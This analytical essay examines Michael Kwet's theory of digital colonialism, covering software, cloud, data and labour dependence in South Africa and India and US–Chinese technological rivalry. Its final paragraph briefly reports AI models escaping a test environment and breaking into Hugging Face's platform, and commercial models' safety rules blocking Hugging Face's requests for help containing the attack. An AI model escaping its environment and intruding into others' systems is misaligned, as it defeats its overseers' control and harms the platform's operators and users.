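# Michael Kwet's critique of US Big Tech and AI as imperial power

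## Michael Kwet's work and the idea of digital colonialism

Michael Kwet is a sociologist who studies the power of Big Tech, the largest US technology companies (chiefly Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Apple), over the Global South. He calls this power digital colonialism. The Global South is the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, many of them former colonies. Big Tech companies own much of the software, equipment and data on which schools, businesses and governments in those countries depend. Kwet argues that this ownership gives the United States power over these countries comparable to what European states once had through ports, railways and gunboats.

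The phrase "digital colonialism" is older than Kwet's work. The communications scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, found it in a 2013 text and credited Kwet with a more developed version. Nothias (2025), in *An intellectual history of digital colonialism*, gives much of the credit to digital rights activists from the Global South. The historian Quinn Slobodian, in *Digital Bandung* (The Ideas Letter, 2026), counted more than 1,000 citations of Kwet's main article.

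### Career and main works

Kwet earned his doctorate at Rhodes University in South Africa. For his thesis, *Digital Colonialism* (2019), he read policy documents and interviewed officials about a government plan to bring digital teaching into every public school, and concluded that the plan followed US companies and US models. He drew on anarchism, from which he took a suspicion of both state and corporate authority, and on the free software philosophy of Richard Stallman and Eben Moglen. Free and open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share it, which Stallman and Moglen see as a matter of political freedom more than of price or convenience. Kwet also followed Moglen in dividing the digital world into hardware, software and network connections. In later writing he calls these together the "means of computation" and treats them as property.

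Bot Populi's undated author page, *Michael Kwet*, lists Kwet as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Johannesburg's Centre for Social Change and a visiting fellow of Yale Law School's Information Society Project. By April 2026 he was a Senior Researcher at the Johannesburg centre, according to *Digital Colonialism* (2026), the Center for the Humanities' notice of a New York panel on which he spoke. The notice does not mention a Yale post. He has also written for general readers in outlets including Al Jazeera, the New York Times, The Intercept, Wired and the South African Mail & Guardian.

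The journal Race & Class first published the theory in January 2019, in Kwet's article *Digital colonialism* (2019), subtitled "US empire and the new imperialism in the Global South". The thesis followed in March. In 2021 the Transnational Institute, a left-wing research body, and the magazine ROAR published his essay *Digital colonialism*. It is the clearest short statement of the theory and the first of two paired essays, the second of which deals with digital socialism. He set out that alternative more fully in "The Digital Tech Deal", a 2022 article in Race & Class proposing common ownership of digital technology. The Good Robot, a podcast that has interviewed him, also lists an essay on "digital ecosocialism" and *The Cambridge Handbook of Race and Surveillance* (2023), which he edited. In 2024 he wrote an essay for Al Jazeera on US technology firms and Israel, and Pluto Press published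 his book *Digital Degrowth* (2024) that August.

Kwet's range widened over time. His early work is about South Africa and who controls software. The 2021 essay covers the ecological crisis only in a short paragraph near the end, but his book *Digital Degrowth* is named after a proposed response to it. Degrowth means a planned cut in total material and energy use, with wealth redistributed within and between countries. The book's chapters include "Cloud Colonialism", "Digital Ecocide" and "The Big Tech Military Machine".

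### The definition, and the comparison with classic colonialism

Kwet defines digital colonialism as using digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. He gives this broad definition more structure in his 2019 article. In the abstract, which Statewatch reproduced, he argues that control lies at the "architecture level", in software, hardware and networks, and that other forms of domination follow from it.

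One form of digital colonialism that Kwet describes is economic. Firms collect rent, which in this literature means income from owning something others need, such as a patent or a platform, rather than from producing more. Kwet's example is Apple, which earns rent on the designs and brand of its phones, while the Foxconn plants that assemble them and the Congolese mines that supply the minerals accept Apple's terms. He calls another form imperial control, in which whoever runs the systems through which people work, read and talk also has direct power over political and cultural life. He also describes "global surveillance capitalism", the collection of data about people everywhere for the profit of US corporations.

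The 2021 essay sets all this beside the colonialism of earlier centuries, item by item.

| Classic colonialism | Digital counterpart, according to Kwet |
|---|---|
| Ports and railways | Undersea fibre-optic cables, some with strands that Google and Facebook own or lease |
| Heavy machinery | Cloud server farms, with Amazon and Microsoft dominant |
| Engineers and chemists | Programmers on $250,000 a year or more |
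| Colonial labour | Miners in Congo and Latin America, data labellers in China and Africa, content moderators in Asia |
| Structures for watching workers | Platforms, and spy agencies such as the US National Security Agency |
| Raw materials | Data |
| Manufactured goods sold back to the colony | Services based on artificial intelligence |
| Seizure and settlement of land | None given |

The cables are the closest match, since the British empire already relied on undersea telegraph lines in the nineteenth century. The server farms are used for cloud computing, which means running software and storing data on a provider's computers instead of one's own. Kwet points out in the thesis that the cloud consists of racks of machines in warehouses, and that those machines have owners. He compares these server farms to military bases as well as to machinery.

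Data fits the colonial comparison less neatly. Kwet argues that powerful countries take it in cheaply, process it, and sell the result back as a finished service, much as Britain might buy raw cotton and sell cloth. But a company can copy a record of someone's movements and leave the original in place, whereas mining removes the ore. The poorer country instead loses the income and skill that come from processing the data, and perhaps its privacy.

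Kwet's argument is stronger on labour, because people do the work and somebody pays them. By his figures, a content moderator in India, who reviews and removes violent and sexual posts, could earn as little as $3,500 a year, even after a rise from $1,400. Lithium miners in Argentina made between $300 and $1,800 a month, while Australian miners made around $9,000. He describes such gaps as unequal exchange, trade in which poorer countries give more labour and resources than they receive. But Australia also exports lithium, and nobody would call it a digital colony for that, so mining for foreign electronics firms cannot by itself make the relation colonial. That must depend on the terms of the exchange. Kwet's wage figures suggest bad terms but do not measure them, since he adjusts neither for prices nor for output per worker.

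### The dispute over the word

Couldry and Mejias's theory of data colonialism differs from Kwet's in what it treats as colonial. In *The Costs of Connection*, they argue that companies now appropriate human life itself by converting it into data for profit. They compare this with the original seizure of land and insist that there is "nothing metaphorical" about it. The comparison is based on function, because they argue that the data industry, like historical colonialism, acquires resources on a vast scale and makes the taking seem natural. By this account, Europeans and Americans are therefore among the colonised, and China is a second centre of power.

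Two hypothetical cases show how Kwet's theory differs from Couldry and Mejias's. Suppose a school in Limpopo runs Microsoft software on machines that send no data abroad. In Kwet's theory, the school still depends on foreign property, and a country full of such schools is in a colonial position. Couldry and Mejias would have little to object to, since nobody is extracting data. A London commuter whose phone sends her every stop to an advertising firm is central to their theory but marginal at best to Kwet's.

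Couldry and Mejias have also criticised Kwet directly. They write that he looks only at US firms and has little to say about Chinese ones in Africa, though they find his case for the greater reach of the American companies eloquent. Their larger worry is that his whole account could be redescribed as "global surveillance capitalism" in a formerly colonised setting, without colonialism explaining anything. They would like more on what the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano called coloniality, the survival of colonial hierarchies in who produces knowledge and whose knowledge counts. The criticism applies to part of Kwet's theory, but he himself uses "global surveillance capitalism" for only one of several forms of domination. A firm can collect rent on a patent, for example, without surveillance.

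Renata Ávila Pinto, who heads the Open Knowledge Foundation and says she began using the term "digital colonialism" nearly two decades ago, says she has never seen it as a matter of the Global South against the Global North. In an interview with the Green European Journal, in *Digital Colonialism* (2026), she described one per cent of people against the other 99, with a small group in California colonising Europeans and North Americans along with everyone else. Kwet also considers class. His 2021 essay describes Big Tech working with corporate and state elites in the South, and his thesis finds that South African policy served the ruling classes of both South Africa and the United States. But he still distinguishes between nations because the owners, profits and best-paid jobs are mostly in the United States.

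His later wording makes that position harder to hold. Daire Ní Chnáimh, reviewing Kwet's *Digital Degrowth* for the British socialist group rs21, quotes a line in which he calls the world's countries, in effect, "digital colonies of the United States". If so, Germany and Japan are colonies too, and Kwet needs another argument for the special place of the Global South. He has one in the unequal division of labour, since Germans do not generally label images for a few dollars a day. Still, a reader could fairly ask what a digital colony is. Ní Chnáimh is warm about the book overall but complains that Kwet uses "digital colonialism" throughout without spending enough time defining it or distinguishing it from other colonialisms. She also asks whether US capital controls these countries or only profits from them.

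Other critics doubt that "colonialism" is a useful term where there has been no conquest. The geographer Jim Thatcher and colleagues proposed "data colonialism" in 2016 as a metaphor. A year later the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned against treating every unequal relation between countries as neocolonial, arguing that this reduces formerly colonised peoples to victims with no agency. Calzati (2021), in *Decolonising “Data Colonialism”*, faults Couldry and Mejias for an "essentialist" idea of colonialism that overlooks its material history. Smyrnaios (2026), in *Beyond techno-feudalism*, prefers the term "digital imperialism".

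Slobodian makes the longest historical argument against the term. He writes that empires were states that governed diverse populations through hierarchy and delegation, and that calling the power of multinational companies "empire" does no harm but "adds little analytically". People under colonial rule could hardly miss it, whereas most people never see their data being taken. Real empires also worked through local middlemen, or compradors, and gave as well as took, though unequally. More than half of Americans own technology shares, directly or through their pensions, so many of the people said to be colonized are also shareholders.

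Most of this is aimed at Couldry and Mejias, and it applies unevenly to Kwet. He argues that wealth flows to America, so American pensioners who profit from Big Tech don't contradict his theory. The invisibility of data collection also matters less to his critique, which covers physical labour such as cobalt mining, and miners know what their working day is like. He already discusses compradors, though only in outline. Writing in the Mail & Guardian about Amazon's planned headquarters in Cape Town, he criticised the head of the local developer, Zenprop, who stood to gain from it. The point about giving does apply to Kwet, who writes almost nothing in his 2021 essay about what people in the Global South get from a search engine or a cheap phone. Without that, it is hard to say how unequal the exchange is.

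Couldry and Mejias replied to Slobodian in *AI's Colonial Reckoning* (1 December 2026). They agree that capitalism still orders the world, and they reduce colonialism to two principles: the drive to seize vast assets for an elite, and the mindset that justifies the seizure. They consider training language models on nearly everything that writers and artists have made a clear example of colonialism in this sense.

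Kwet would probably answer differently. His 2021 essay describes classic colonialism as control of territory and infrastructure, the extraction of labour, knowledge and goods, and the use of state power, and it stresses that colonial methods changed over centuries as new technologies arrived. On that reading, land was one means of domination among others, and a country can lose control of its infrastructure while keeping its territory. CCCB Lab's *Countering Digital Colonialism* defends the term on similar grounds, arguing that it describes the erosion of the conditions that make sovereignty possible. As for a tighter definition, Kwet opened his thesis by remarking, invoking Noam Chomsky, that complete definitions are hard to find even in mathematics.

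This deals with land better than with self-government. A colony could not normally legislate against the power that ruled it, but Brazil has forced Elon Musk's X to answer to its courts, as Slobodian notes. Kwet (2019) gives a similar example in *Digital colonialism is threatening the Global South*, recalling that Facebook had to cancel Free Basics, its scheme for free access to a limited set of websites, in India. Kwet's theory allows for such victories but treats them as minor as long as the government that wins them still runs on foreign software and servers.

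## How ownership of software, cloud and data creates dependence

Kwet thinks foreign ownership of software and servers matters more than the occasional legal victory because it creates dependence. His works describe four steps in this process, though he never lists them as a sequence. Copyright lets firms charge rent for software. Cloud services then take away the freedoms that open-source licences gave users. Data from those services improves the firms' AI products, which attract more users and so produce more data. Workers in the Global South do the low-paid work behind the products, such as mining and data labelling.

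### Copyright and South African schools

A program costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy. Borrowing an illustration from Moglen, Kwet asks in his thesis what could justify starvation if people could copy a loaf of bread like a file. Copyright lets the owner forbid copying and so charge each user a fee that has little to do with the cost of serving that user. Kwet accepts the usual defence of these fees, that somebody must pay programmers, but points to other ways to pay them, such as the tax vouchers that the economist Dean Baker has proposed for entertainment.

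Copyright protects only a particular program, though. Anyone may write a rival to Microsoft Word, and volunteers have done so and given it away. A firm can keep charging rent only if its customers find it hard to switch, and most of Kwet's evidence from South African schools is about why switching is hard.

South Africa had planned to avoid this kind of dependence. In 2007 its Cabinet adopted a preference for free and open-source software across the public sector, including schools, unless a proprietary product was considerably better. Kwet (2022) writes in *Digital Colonialism and Infrastructure-as-Debt* that the government never put the policy widely into practice. Microsoft had already offered its software free to every school in 2002. President Thabo Mbeki accepted, and six thousand schools had the software by 2004. In his 2021 essay Kwet reported that Microsoft had contracts with at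 least five of the nine provincial education departments, and described an "army" of Microsoft trainers teaching teachers to use the company's products.

The final school examination also made it harder for schools to leave Microsoft. Alister Payne, whose company CloudEd worked with Google's products, told Kwet in 2016 that the exam tested pupils on Microsoft Word, Excel and Access rather than on word processing or spreadsheets in general. A school that moved to a free office suite would put its candidates at a disadvantage. Payne also estimated that Microsoft collected about R20 million a year in licence fees from each of six provinces, or R120 million in all. The figure is rough because he was guessing at a competitor's sales. The examination is better evidence of dependence, but the South African state set it and could have rewritten it.

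In 2015 and 2016, Kwet asked officials why they had not followed their own policy. One in Gauteng's education department said that with proprietary software there was a company to call if the system went down. Another, in the telecommunications department, said some departments had tried open-source programs but stopped because they had trouble connecting them to proprietary systems. Judith Bishop of Microsoft argued that schools would need a large staff of their own technicians. Kwet replied that open-source projects also issue regular security updates, citing a 2009 study that found no significant difference between how open-source and proprietary suppliers patch their software. He added that the policy already allowed for higher short-term support costs for the sake of later independence.

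That deals with security better than with support. A rural school with a broken server needs someone to come and repair it, and the government never hired enough people to do so. South African administrators are therefore partly to blame. But Microsoft also worked hard to keep Linux, the main open-source operating system, out of schools. Kwet quotes a 2008 Wall Street Journal report that Microsoft had proposed paying a government contractor $400,000 under a joint-marketing agreement while urging the contractor to replace Linux with Windows on thousands of school laptops.

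As a doctoral student, Kwet used the Mail & Guardian to urge ministers to weigh recurring licence costs before they began Operation Phakisa Education, the plan his thesis later examined. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, call that plan a failed reform. Microsoft's role in South African education did not depend on the plan. The Mail & Guardian has since reported the launch of Ikamva Digital, a training platform for technical colleges that Microsoft developed with Germany's state development agency and that the higher education department supports.

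### How the cloud gets round open-source licences

Many open-source licences require anyone who distributes a modified copy of a program to share its source code too. A cloud provider runs the program on its own machines and sends users only the results. Because it doesn't distribute a copy, it can keep its changes private without breaking the licence. This lets it turn volunteers' shared work into a service that users can't inspect or alter.

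Free software developers responded with the Affero General Public License, which requires anyone who runs a program as a network service to publish the code. Kwet says too few projects adopted it to make much difference. Even with the source code, a school would still need servers, technicians and a way to get its own records back.

The Indian state of Kerala has tested this more thoroughly than anywhere else Kwet has written about. He gives the history in *Flying the KITE High Against Digital Colonialism*, published by Bot Populi. In the early 2000s Microsoft joined the police in raiding Kerala's schools for pirated software. The backlash helped a teachers' union and free software activists win their campaign, and the state made open-source software compulsory in public schools. By 2011 about 500,000 students were using it, in the largest public-sector Linux deployment in the world.

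After the pandemic moved lessons online, Kerala began adopting Google's free education package in 2021, against its own policy. Google offered accounts to 4.7 million students and 170,000 teachers. The head of KITE, the state company that runs the school programme, told Kwet that KITE had nothing else in place for so many users. Praveen Arimbrathodiyil, an activist who opposed the decision, conceded that running open-source video calls for millions of people would be "a massive cost".

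Kerala stopped using the Google services that same year, and KITE moved its data to a government data centre. The return to classrooms presumably made this easier. Two decades of using open-source software had not kept Google out, because the state lacked computing capacity and Google offered it for free. A government that wants to avoid this dependence has to pay for servers as well as choose open-source software.

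### Infrastructure-as-debt

Google's offer to Kerala resembles what Kwet calls "infrastructure-as-debt". He compares this to the debt crisis that followed the 1970s, when poor countries could not repay their heavy borrowing from lenders in the North. The International Monetary Fund then required them to cut social spending and privatise public services. Kwet argues that a technology company can gain similar power over a poor country or institution by providing infrastructure it badly wants, without lending anything.

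Kwet's main example is the Tshimologong Precinct, a technology centre that the University of the Witwatersrand opened in Johannesburg in September 2016. Microsoft was a founding partner, and the precinct houses its App Factory, where apprentices learn to build applications for Microsoft software. IBM put a research laboratory there as part of a ten-year investment programme, worth R700 million (about $47 million), agreed with the trade department. Cisco added R12 million. In The Good Robot's *Big Tech's Colonial Takeover with Michael Kwet*, he described a quid pro quo in which the university gets a building it could not otherwise afford, for what are "pennies" to the companies, and in return spreads their software and keeps quiet about their conduct.

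Unlike a loan, the precinct comes with no sum to repay and no penalty for default, and it belongs to Wits. If there is a debt, it consists of gratitude and the hope of more money, and Kwet has to show that these change what people do. He has some evidence on software, since the App Factory trains people for Microsoft's products at a public institution that, under the 2007 policy, should have preferred open-source ones. He admits, though, that the precinct does not teach Microsoft products exclusively. He has less evidence that people stay silent. He writes that discussion of digital colonialism will "almost certainly" be off the table but names nobody whom the precinct discouraged from speaking. One Wits professor, Naidoo (2025), warned in *The land grab we're not talking about is digital* that South Africans could become "digital tenants in their own land", though he works in the business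 school and not at the precinct.

The argument works better where the company keeps the property, because a country would find it much harder to replace an undersea cable than Wits would to paint over a sponsor's name. Google's parent Alphabet built the Equiano cable along Africa's coast, and Meta backs another, 2Africa. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *New Research Proposed Undersea Cables in Africa Exemplify Digital Colonialism* (2024), Esther Mwema and Abeba Birhane found that such projects, often presented as altruism, leave the two companies owning infrastructure that African internet users rely on.

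### The data loop and generative AI

Kwet describes a feedback loop in which data strengthens the leading firm. The provider records what people do on its service, and engineers use the records to improve its AI. The better service draws more users, who leave more records. A local competitor starts with few users and little data, so its product is worse and it stays small. The early leader's advantage grows, and everyone else buys the finished service from it.

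The loop works only if extra data keeps improving the product and rivals have no other source of it. Neither is certain, because a program improves less from its ten-millionth photograph of a cat than from its thousandth, and a government could require companies to share data or stop them collecting it.

South African schools are a weaker example of dependence through data than of dependence through software. The Michael and Susan Dell Foundation offers provinces a platform called Data Driven District, which gathers pupils' grades, attendance and "social issues" and tracks teachers. Schools upload the records weekly, and the eventual aim is real-time monitoring. Microsoft proposed to the national education department that it collect data "for the lifecycle of the user", from school into adulthood for those who kept their Office accounts. Kwet has good reason to call this surveillance, but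 the stated purpose in both cases was to inform officials, and he does not show that any company used the records to train a product.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, fits the loop less well. Kwet published his essay in 2021, before ChatGPT, and his example of machine learning was a program that needs millions of pictures to recognise the letter A. Muldoon and Wu list companies' private data as only one of several things the newer systems need, along with text and images that developers often take from the web without consent, examples labelled by low-paid workers, and many specialised processors. OpenAI had no search engine or social network when it released ChatGPT in 2022, yet it got ahead of Google and Facebook, which had been collecting data on their users for well over a decade.

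According to a 2025 account by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, Microsoft supplied OpenAI with cloud capacity at a fraction of the usual cost, and OpenAI agreed to spend billions of dollars on cloud services and hand over a share of its future revenue. As of spring 2025 that share was 20 per cent, and OpenAI was paying more than $1 billion a year for Microsoft's services, although the partnership was no longer exclusive. Anthropic had made similar arrangements with Google and Amazon, and France's Mistral had a deal with Microsoft.

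This dependence continues after a model is finished, because each answer uses processor time that somebody must pay for. Greater efficiency doesn't necessarily make customers less dependent. AI Now argues that when answers become cheaper, people ask for more of them, so the cloud companies sell more in total. Newer cloud firms are dependent too. When CoreWeave prepared to go public in 2025, its filings showed heavy debts and an almost complete reliance on large technology companies such as Microsoft, with which it was supposed to compete.

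The big firms also own the programs through which people encounter AI. Microsoft adds its Copilot assistant to its office software, and Google puts its Gemini model into search. The University of Oxford's *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty* lists US firms as dominant in Africa's everyday applications, through which they gather user data and advertising revenue. Kwet's theory would imply that a school whose pupils sit an exam on Word is a likely customer for Copilot.

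Kwet's argument about the cloud has grown stronger since 2021, while the data loop on its own explains less than it did. Cecilia Rikap, whose idea of "intellectual monopoly" Kwet used in the 2021 essay, now also treats the cloud as central. She has written a book on corporate power, *The Rulers*, and in *How Cloud Giants Wield Their Power Against Us All* (2026), an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us, she discussed how companies use their power to influence politics as well as markets. However, AI Now's evidence comes mostly from American developers. A start-up in Lagos has far less bargaining power than OpenAI and is probably more dependent, but AI Now did not measure that.

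### Mining, labelling and moderation

Kwet's labour figures, including the $3,500 a year for an Indian content moderator, date from 2021. He put the Democratic Republic of Congo's share of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries, at more than 70 per cent. A US appeals court put the share at nearly two-thirds in a 2024 opinion quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The judges wrote that many informal cobalt miners there are children pushed into the work by extreme poverty. Cobalt goes into car batteries as well as phones and computers, so not all of this mining serves the digital economy.

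When Kwet wrote, fourteen Congolese families were suing Apple, Tesla, Alphabet, Dell and Microsoft, accusing them of benefiting from child labour. A district judge dismissed the case in November 2021, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the dismissal on 5 March 2024. According to Justia's summary, *Doe v. Apple Inc* (2024), the appeals court held that the injured miners and their representatives had standing to seek damages, but that buying an unspecified amount of cobalt through the global supply chain was not participation in a "venture" with the suppliers, which the anti-trafficking law required.

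Stempel reports in *US court sides with Apple, Tesla, other tech companies over child labor* that the families had not sued the suppliers, which included Glencore and China's Zhejiang Huayou Cobalt. The families' lawyer said they were "far from finished". In July 2025 the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit (2025), cited the ruling in a case that eight Malians had brought against cocoa importers over forced labour on farms in Côte d'Ivoire.

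The families' defeat gives Kwet's argument some support. He argues that Apple and its peers direct the whole commodity chain, and the ruling allows a company to buy from the bottom of such a chain without answering for what happens there. But if the companies controlled their suppliers as closely as he says, the families should have had a better chance of proving a joint venture, for which the court required more than their evidence of purchases.

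Dependence is easier to trace in data labelling, because the platform sets the price of each task. Posada (2026) interviewed 38 data workers for *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, and analysed web traffic and the instructions that annotators receive. He set out to study Latin America as a whole, but most of the workers he found were in Venezuela, where an economic collapse had made even small payments in dollars attractive.

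He opens his book with one Venezuelan family. The father had taught computer science, and the mother had trained as an administrative technician. During the pandemic, their 13-year-old son opened an account on a platform called Hive and used an old laptop from a government scheme for schoolchildren to label images of roads and cars. Eventually he earned 18 cents. His father made just over $2 on his first day, and in December 2020 the family reached $20 in a single day. Early in 2021 the rates fell sharply. By that summer the family could not reach the $5 a week that Hive required for a payout. They told Posada they were grateful for what the work had once brought in, but could not go on.

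The thirty-eight interviews show how power works in the job. The platforms could cut rates or withdraw tasks, and the family could do nothing about it except leave. The government laptop made the work possible but gave them no say over their pay. The interviews cannot establish average pay, and Posada spoke to this family before ChatGPT existed.

Ownership of software and servers allows companies to benefit from workers who have few alternatives, but it did not cause Venezuela's collapse or Congo's poverty. This step is therefore the least dependent on the other three. A country could run all its schools on Linux and still have people labelling photographs for cents. Better jobs would change that, as would wage rules that platforms could not avoid by moving the tasks elsewhere. Supplying the digital industry does not bring access to its services either. Dube (2026), in *Future disconnect*,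 reports that many young people in South African towns that mine platinum metals used in digital hardware still struggle to get a reliable internet connection.

### Do countries choose this?

The main objection to Kwet is that countries adopt these products because they are useful and often free. Kerala got an online classroom for its pupils during a pandemic. South African officials wanted software that came with support. Johannesburg's five-year, R200 million agreement with Microsoft in 2016 promised free computer training to a million residents, and basic office skills help people find work.

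Kwet replies that a gift can shape later choices, and he calls Microsoft's school offer a "free sample". Under the provincial agreements, teachers and pupils could install the software on up to five home devices at no charge, but they would have to pay to keep using it after leaving school. By Kwet's figure, more than half of South Africans lived on less than about $3 a day. When he raised this with Bishop, she answered that people buy beer and cigarettes, and "you can't really say you mustn't buy software these days". Poor children often rely on a government or company for their only computer, so whoever supplies the device also decides what is on it. Those who become programmers will tend to write for the system they know.

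This is persuasive about pupils, who had no part in the decision, but less so about governments. Kwet never compares the licence fees with the full cost of running an open-source system in every South African school, including technicians, so readers can't tell from his work whether officials made a bad bargain. Some institutions also held back. In 2017 Google said it had trained a million young Africans in digital skills, but only 70,000 of them were in South Africa, compared with 450,000 in Nigeria and 400,000 in Kenya. Google blamed a lack of "buy-in from government and universities", and its head of policy in South Africa said the company would push harder.

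## American dominance, the race with China and generative AI

Kwet thinks that governments and other buyers who dislike depending on Google or Microsoft mostly don't have a real Chinese alternative. Politicians and journalists often describe the US and China as close rivals for technological leadership, but in his 2021 essay Kwet called it "highly misleading" to portray them as equal contenders. One of his targets was a 2019 United Nations report that described the digital economy as highly concentrated in the two countries. He objected that most of China's technology industry is dominant only inside China.

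### Market position and profits

Kwet supports this by comparing how widely the two countries' products are used outside their home markets. In 2021 he found that American companies led in search engines, browsers, operating systems, office software, cloud services, social networks and online advertising, among other categories. He named a few Chinese exceptions: Huawei's 5G equipment, Hikvision's and Dahua's surveillance cameras, and TikTok. Leaving out the home markets makes sense for a theory of colonialism, since the hundreds of millions of Chinese people who use WeChat give China no power over Kenya. But a list of categories doesn't show how large each one is, so business networking counts as much as phone operating systems.

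To measure American dominance, Kwet relies on the economist Sean Starrs, who compares countries by the profits of their companies. Starrs objects that national output treats states as self-contained, like "billiard balls on a table", when companies spread production across many countries. He sorted the Forbes list of the world's 2,000 largest publicly traded companies into 25 sectors and calculated each country's share of the profits. In 2013, American companies led in 18 of them.

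An iPhone shows why Starrs's measure gives a different picture from trade figures. In an example with invented numbers, Foxconn assembles an iPhone in China, declares it at $500 and ships it to Brazil, where it sells for $900. Chinese exports rise by the full $500, even if $400 of that paid for parts from Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. Shops, shippers and the Brazilian tax office take some of the $400 added after the phone leaves the factory, and Apple keeps much of the rest for its design, software and brand. Export statistics therefore make the phone look like a Chinese success. Starrs's measure counts Apple's profit as American and Foxconn's much smaller profit as Taiwanese, because Foxconn's owners are in Taiwan.

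In his 2021 essay, Kwet cites Starrs's later figures. American companies took 76 per cent of profits in software and services, and Chinese companies took 10 per cent. The shares were 63 and 6 per cent in technology hardware, and 43 and 10 per cent in electronics. Kwet compiled his own figures for his 2024 book. Ní Chnáimh reports from these that American companies had 48 per cent of the world semiconductor market and Chinese companies 7 per cent, while the shares in cloud infrastructure were 73 and 6 per cent.

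The book also covers the thousand or so largest technology companies. In an excerpt published by Truthdig, *The case for digital degrowth*, Kwet puts the American share at 77 per cent of their market value and 59 per cent of their revenue, and China's at 6 and 11 per cent. He calls the popular belief that the two countries are nearly level "pure fantasy". The American lead is about thirteen to one by market value and about five to one by revenue. Part of the larger gap reflects what investors expect the companies to earn in future.

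Starrs's measure is also limited to publicly traded companies. It therefore omits the profits of two of Kwet's own Chinese exceptions, Huawei and TikTok's owner ByteDance, which were both private when he wrote. Including them would narrow the American lead, though it could hardly close gaps this wide.

Profit can also be a poor guide to power. Kwet compares today's fibre-optic cables to colonial railways, and manufacturers need germanium for the cables' cores. China produces about 79 per cent of the world's germanium, a minor by-product of zinc that makes nobody very rich. When China restricted exports of germanium and gallium in 2023, in response to American chip controls, it tightened the supply of a material that every new data centre needs. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, describes China as the leading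 refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic minerals.

### Computing power in 2025 and 2026

Goujon and colleagues want the US to lead a coalition against Chinese technology, so they have no reason to play down the Chinese challenge, but their figures for cloud computing support Kwet. American AI companies spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese ones in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025. Goujon and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the US had 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in April 2025 and China had 15 per cent.

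China has plenty of electricity for data centres but lacks chips, because US export controls keep the most advanced ones out and its own factories cannot make enough. Goujon and colleagues expect China to be able to make the main processors for between 1.2 million and about 6 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2027. The American company Nvidia had already shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025.

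| Measure | US | China | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profits in software and services | 76% | 10% | Starrs, in Kwet's 2021 essay |
| Profits in technology hardware | 63% | 6% | Starrs, in Kwet's 2021 essay |
| Semiconductor market | 48% | 7% | Kwet's 2024 book |
| Cloud infrastructure | 73% | 6% | Kwet's 2024 book |
| AI computing capacity, April 2025 | 75% | 15% | Epoch AI |
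| Downloads of open-weight models, 2025 | 31% | 41% | Goujon and colleagues |

The semiconductor row makes the US look more self-sufficient than it is. American companies design the leading AI chips, but factories abroad make most of them, and two South Korean companies control roughly 85 per cent of the market for the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Goujon and colleagues scored the chip industry from 0 to 4 on manufacturing equipment, materials and fabrication. The US got 0.7, China got 0.6, and America's partners, chiefly in East Asia and Europe, got 2.5.

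In *Digital Degrowth and ‘Smart’ Cities*, written at the start of 2025, Kwet described American power over the digital economy as "unipolar dominance". In chips, that power depends on the cooperation of Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A school in Limpopo may not notice the difference between one dominant country and an alliance, since it cannot buy an advanced processor from anyone outside the group. But an alliance can split, and a theory centred on a single empire doesn't account for that.

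Kwet also underrates China in telecommunications. Since 2018, the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE have made about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 countries. He mentions Huawei as an exception, but network connections are one of the three parts of what he calls the means of computation, and many of these sales are in the countries he writes about.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

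Kwet's claim is weakest for AI models. Chinese companies specialise in open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The best known of these companies, DeepSeek, attracted worldwide attention in early 2025 with its cheap and capable models. That year users downloaded Chinese models more than two billion times from Hugging Face, the main public library for open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen family had over 1.4 billion downloads, compared with 544 million for Meta's models and 484 million for DeepSeek's.

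The download count doesn't show how many people use these models, because one company's automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times. It is also broken down by the developer's country, not the downloader's, so it is weak evidence of how far the models have spread in the Global South. The argument that they appeal to countries there is mainly about price. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* argues that many countries find cheap, accessible Chinese models attractive even where using them may carry real risks, especially when there is no American alternative. R Street, an American free-market think tank, wants Washington to promote American models in response.

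Chinese models are close behind American ones in capability. According to Goujon and colleagues, American companies have developed every model that advanced the frontier since 2023, and Chinese models have followed three to fourteen months later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap was mainly one of computing power. Chinese developers have made their training methods more efficient. Some have also rented servers abroad, smuggled in banned chips or trained their models on the output of American ones. Outsiders cannot tell how much of their progress depended on American technology, which leaves Kwet some room to argue that even China is partly dependent on it.

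He has addressed these models only briefly. In a 2026 article for Truthdig he wrote that China "isn't even close" and that its open-weight models, along with its robotics, minerals and products such as TikTok, are "far from challenging American tech hegemony". He doesn't explain why the models change so little, but his theory suggests it is because a model is useless without a computer to run it on.

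If a hospital group in Nairobi downloads Alibaba's Qwen to summarise patients' notes, it pays nothing for the model but still pays for the hardware. If it has no suitable machines, it rents some from Amazon by the hour. If it buys its own, the processors will probably be Nvidia's. Kerala had much the same problem in 2021, when it had used free software for two decades but had too few servers for online classes.

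Still, the hospitals are better off than they would be with a closed American model. Nobody can take the file back, whereas US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from all users in June 2026. The hospitals can also adapt Qwen to local languages and move it from Amazon to another provider. They thus regain part of what Kwet says users of open-source software lost to cloud services. However, the developer usually keeps the training data, so users cannot rebuild the model from scratch.

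Hugging Face itself relied on this advantage in 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into its platform. Hugging Face first turned to commercial models for help, but their safety rules blocked its requests. It then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, on its own machines to contain the attack.

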